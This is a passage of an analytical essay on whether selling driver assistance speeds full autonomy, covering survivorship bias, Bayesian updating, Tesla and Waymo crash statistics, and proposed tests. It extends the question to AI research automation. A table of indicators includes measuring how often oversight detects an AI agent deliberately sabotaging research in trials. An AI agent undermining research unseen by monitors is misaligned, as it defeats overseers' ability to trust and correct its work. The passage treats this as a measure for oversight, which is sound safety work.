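Failed companies distort the comparison further. Suppose five companies take each route, and on both routes they would need 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 years to succeed. Investors close any company on the direct route that has no service after 11 years, while carmakers on the assisted route survive by selling cars. Two companies then succeed on the direct route, after an average of nine years, and all five succeed on the assisted route, after an average of 12. The direct route looks three years faster, even though the choice of route has no effect on how long a company needs.

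The solution is to keep the failures in the data, recorded as "more than 11 years". Argo AI and Cruise would have to be included this way. It is less clear how to treat carmakers such as Mercedes-Benz and Ford, which sell driver assistance but have no driverless service. If they count as failures, the assistance route looks very slow. If they are excluded because they were not seriously trying, Tesla is almost the only case left. An analyst would need to know each company's aims and budget as recorded at the start, before its success or failure changed how people described them.

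Companies also choose their route for reasons that affect how quickly they reach full automation. A company whose parent is willing to wait for a return can go straight to driverless cars, so if it gets there quickly, the cause might be the parent's support rather than the direct route.

### How much a Tesla success should count

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that selling driver assistance brings driverless cars sooner. Tesla then builds a large driverless service that is as safe as Waymo's. Bayes' rule tells her how far to change her mind:

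odds after = odds before × P(success if the claim is true) / P(success if it is false)

All the probabilities in this example are invented. Say Tesla had a 60% chance of this success if assistance saves time, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The 40% is high because Tesla also has factories, modern AI and Waymo's example to follow. The success raises her odds from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.375, a probability of 27%. A failure would have lowered the probability to 14%, so she should remain doubtful either way.

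The same news should have a much larger effect on someone who accepts Waymo's view, reported by Electrek, that developing an assistance system into a driverless one is a "false summit". Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that this route can work. If it can, they give Tesla the same 60% chance of success. If it can't, they give Tesla a 2% chance, in case it has quietly started again from scratch. Tesla's success should then raise their probability that the route can work from 20% to 88%. It would therefore be strong evidence that the assistance route is possible, but weak evidence that it is quick.

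The first sceptic would learn more from a comparable rival, such as a carmaker that started when Tesla did, with similar money and sensors but no assistance product. Such a rival might still be two years behind when Tesla succeeded. If that delay is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, her probability that the claim is true would rise from 27% to 53%. No such carmaker exists, which is the main reason people can look at the same two companies and still disagree.

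Tesla has not yet shown that it matches Waymo's safety. It had driven 2.12 million driverless miles in Austin by October 18, according to Tesla Mag. A fleet with Waymo's injury-crash rate in the city would average about 1.1 injury crashes over that distance and have a 33% chance of having none.

Tesla also counts injuries more narrowly than Waymo, including only those from crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla says it excluded, for example, a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and someone went to hospital. Waymo counts an injury to anyone at any point in a crash, as long as something touched its car. By Waymo's rule, Tesla's total would be at least one rather than zero.

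If Tesla's cars have Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, they would need to drive roughly 50 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that their rate is below one per million miles. At the half a million miles a week they drove in October, that would take about two years, or less if the fleet keeps growing.

### Better tests for driving

Tesla could measure the technical value of its customers directly, by training the same model with the same amount of computation on three sets of data:

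- recordings from employees' test cars, plus simulation
- the same, plus clips from customers' cars while people drove by hand
- the same, plus customers' corrections of the assistance system

The difference between the last two models matters most, because a carmaker can collect clips of manual driving without selling driver assistance. Someone outside the company should choose the test scenes, since scenes from the fleet would favour the models trained on its data.

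Tesla should also set the thresholds before it sees the results. If customers' corrections cut serious failures by at least half, they would save about six months for a company whose failure rate halves in that time. A cut of less than a tenth would mean customers' supervision had almost no technical value, although it might still pay for the programme. Tesla could distinguish a halving from chance once the weaker model had failed about 50 times. Detecting a cut of a tenth would take about 1,500 failures, which is practical only in simulation.

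A comparison of companies would measure everything a partial product contributes, including money. The standard for full automation could be 50 million rider-only miles with no more than half the injury crash rate of human drivers on the same streets at the same hours. It would also need to limit dangerous incidents that injure nobody, because Waymo could otherwise meet it while its cars drive into closed freeway lanes. Analysts would have to count company and human crashes in the same way. Waymo warns that the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing the number of a company's vehicles in crashes with the number of human crashes can make the company look almost twice as bad as it is.

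Such a comparison needs more companies than exist today. If the route makes no difference and three companies take each one, the three that took the assisted route would still all finish ahead of the other three one time in 20, which just meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With two companies on each route, the same result would happen by chance one time in six.

Researchers also lack the mileage figures. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* identified 159 automated-car crashes that police would probably have recorded, including 89 involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox. It calculates a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available.

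### Tests for software and AI research

A software company can run this experiment because it can undo many of its agents' mistakes. It could randomly assign each new kind of task to one of two routes. Half would go straight to an agent working behind automatic tests, and the other half would first spend a month with a person reviewing every result. The company would then record how long each kind of task took to reach a target defect rate without review, such as one harmful defect per 1,000 jobs. If the reviewed kinds reached that rate sooner, including the month of review, that would support the speed version of the claim. Without random assignment, managers would skip review for the easiest tasks, which would make the direct route look better than it is.

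The company could also train its next model with and without people's corrections, then give both versions new tasks that take several hours. Better code completion, which Cursor achieved, would not be enough to support the claim. A fair threshold might be that the version trained with corrections needs a person to step in on a quarter fewer tasks.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 indicators for AI research, the most useful ones for testing this claim.

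| Indicator | What it would reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Results of AI alone, people alone and both together on the same tasks | Whether a person still improves the work | Expensive, and depends on how skilled the people are |
| How researchers spend their time, recorded by software | Whether they are moving from doing research to reviewing it | Misses thinking away from the screen |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | How many errors review catches | Companies may define defects and review differently |
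| Share of deliberate sabotage that oversight detects in a trial | How well people and monitors notice an agent undermining the research | A trial is less realistic than real work |
| List of actions that AI may take without approval | Which tasks have moved to unsupervised use, and when | Written rules may differ from practice |

Defect rates would be the most valuable of these, but a company probably reviews its riskiest work most carefully, so the reviewed work could have more defects than the rest. Reviewing a random sample would solve this. Suppose a company has people review a random half of 10,000 low-risk changes that have passed their tests. If 20 defects reach users from the reviewed half and 50 from the other, review caught 60% of the defects the tests missed, so the share *c* is 60% for this kind of work.

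Chan and colleagues warn that many of their indicators lag behind events. They also point out that automating the last task that only people can do, such as setting the direction of research, could speed up progress enormously while barely changing the indicators.

Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly AI progresses through a series of research tasks, from engineering to running experiments, having ideas and finally setting strategy. The time between the earlier stages might give some warning of when AI will reach the last one. But they also found that people who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau can each explain away unwelcome data. If a model is bad at operating a mouse, those who expect a plateau see a basic limitation, while those who expect rapid progress see poor software that somebody will soon fix. Both sides should therefore write down beforehand what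 they expect by a given date and what result would change their minds.

### What companies would have to publish

Robotaxi companies would have to separate driverless miles from monitored ones, and break them down by road type, speed and time of day. Tesla has begun to do this. By October 18 its driverless cars had driven 862,000 miles at night, 575,000 in rush hour and 113,000 in rain, according to Tesla Mag. Waymo's public files give its mileage by area within each city. If both companies published mileage by driving conditions and by area, and counted injuries by the same rule, researchers could compare them under similar conditions. Researchers would also need to know how often remote staff step in and how much each company has spent.

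AI companies would have to publish defect rates for reviewed and unreviewed work, when each kind of action stopped needing approval, and how human corrections affected the next model. Chan and colleagues consider defect rates and permission lists moderately to highly sensitive, since they could expose weak oversight or security holes. They suggest that companies share the more sensitive indicators only with auditors or governments, which could publish industry-wide totals.

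Companies would still collect most of the data themselves, and a company that feared regulation might understate how much it had automated. Outside auditors could check the figures, but METR's partly redacted report on Anthropic shows that readers may still have to take the most informative evidence on trust.
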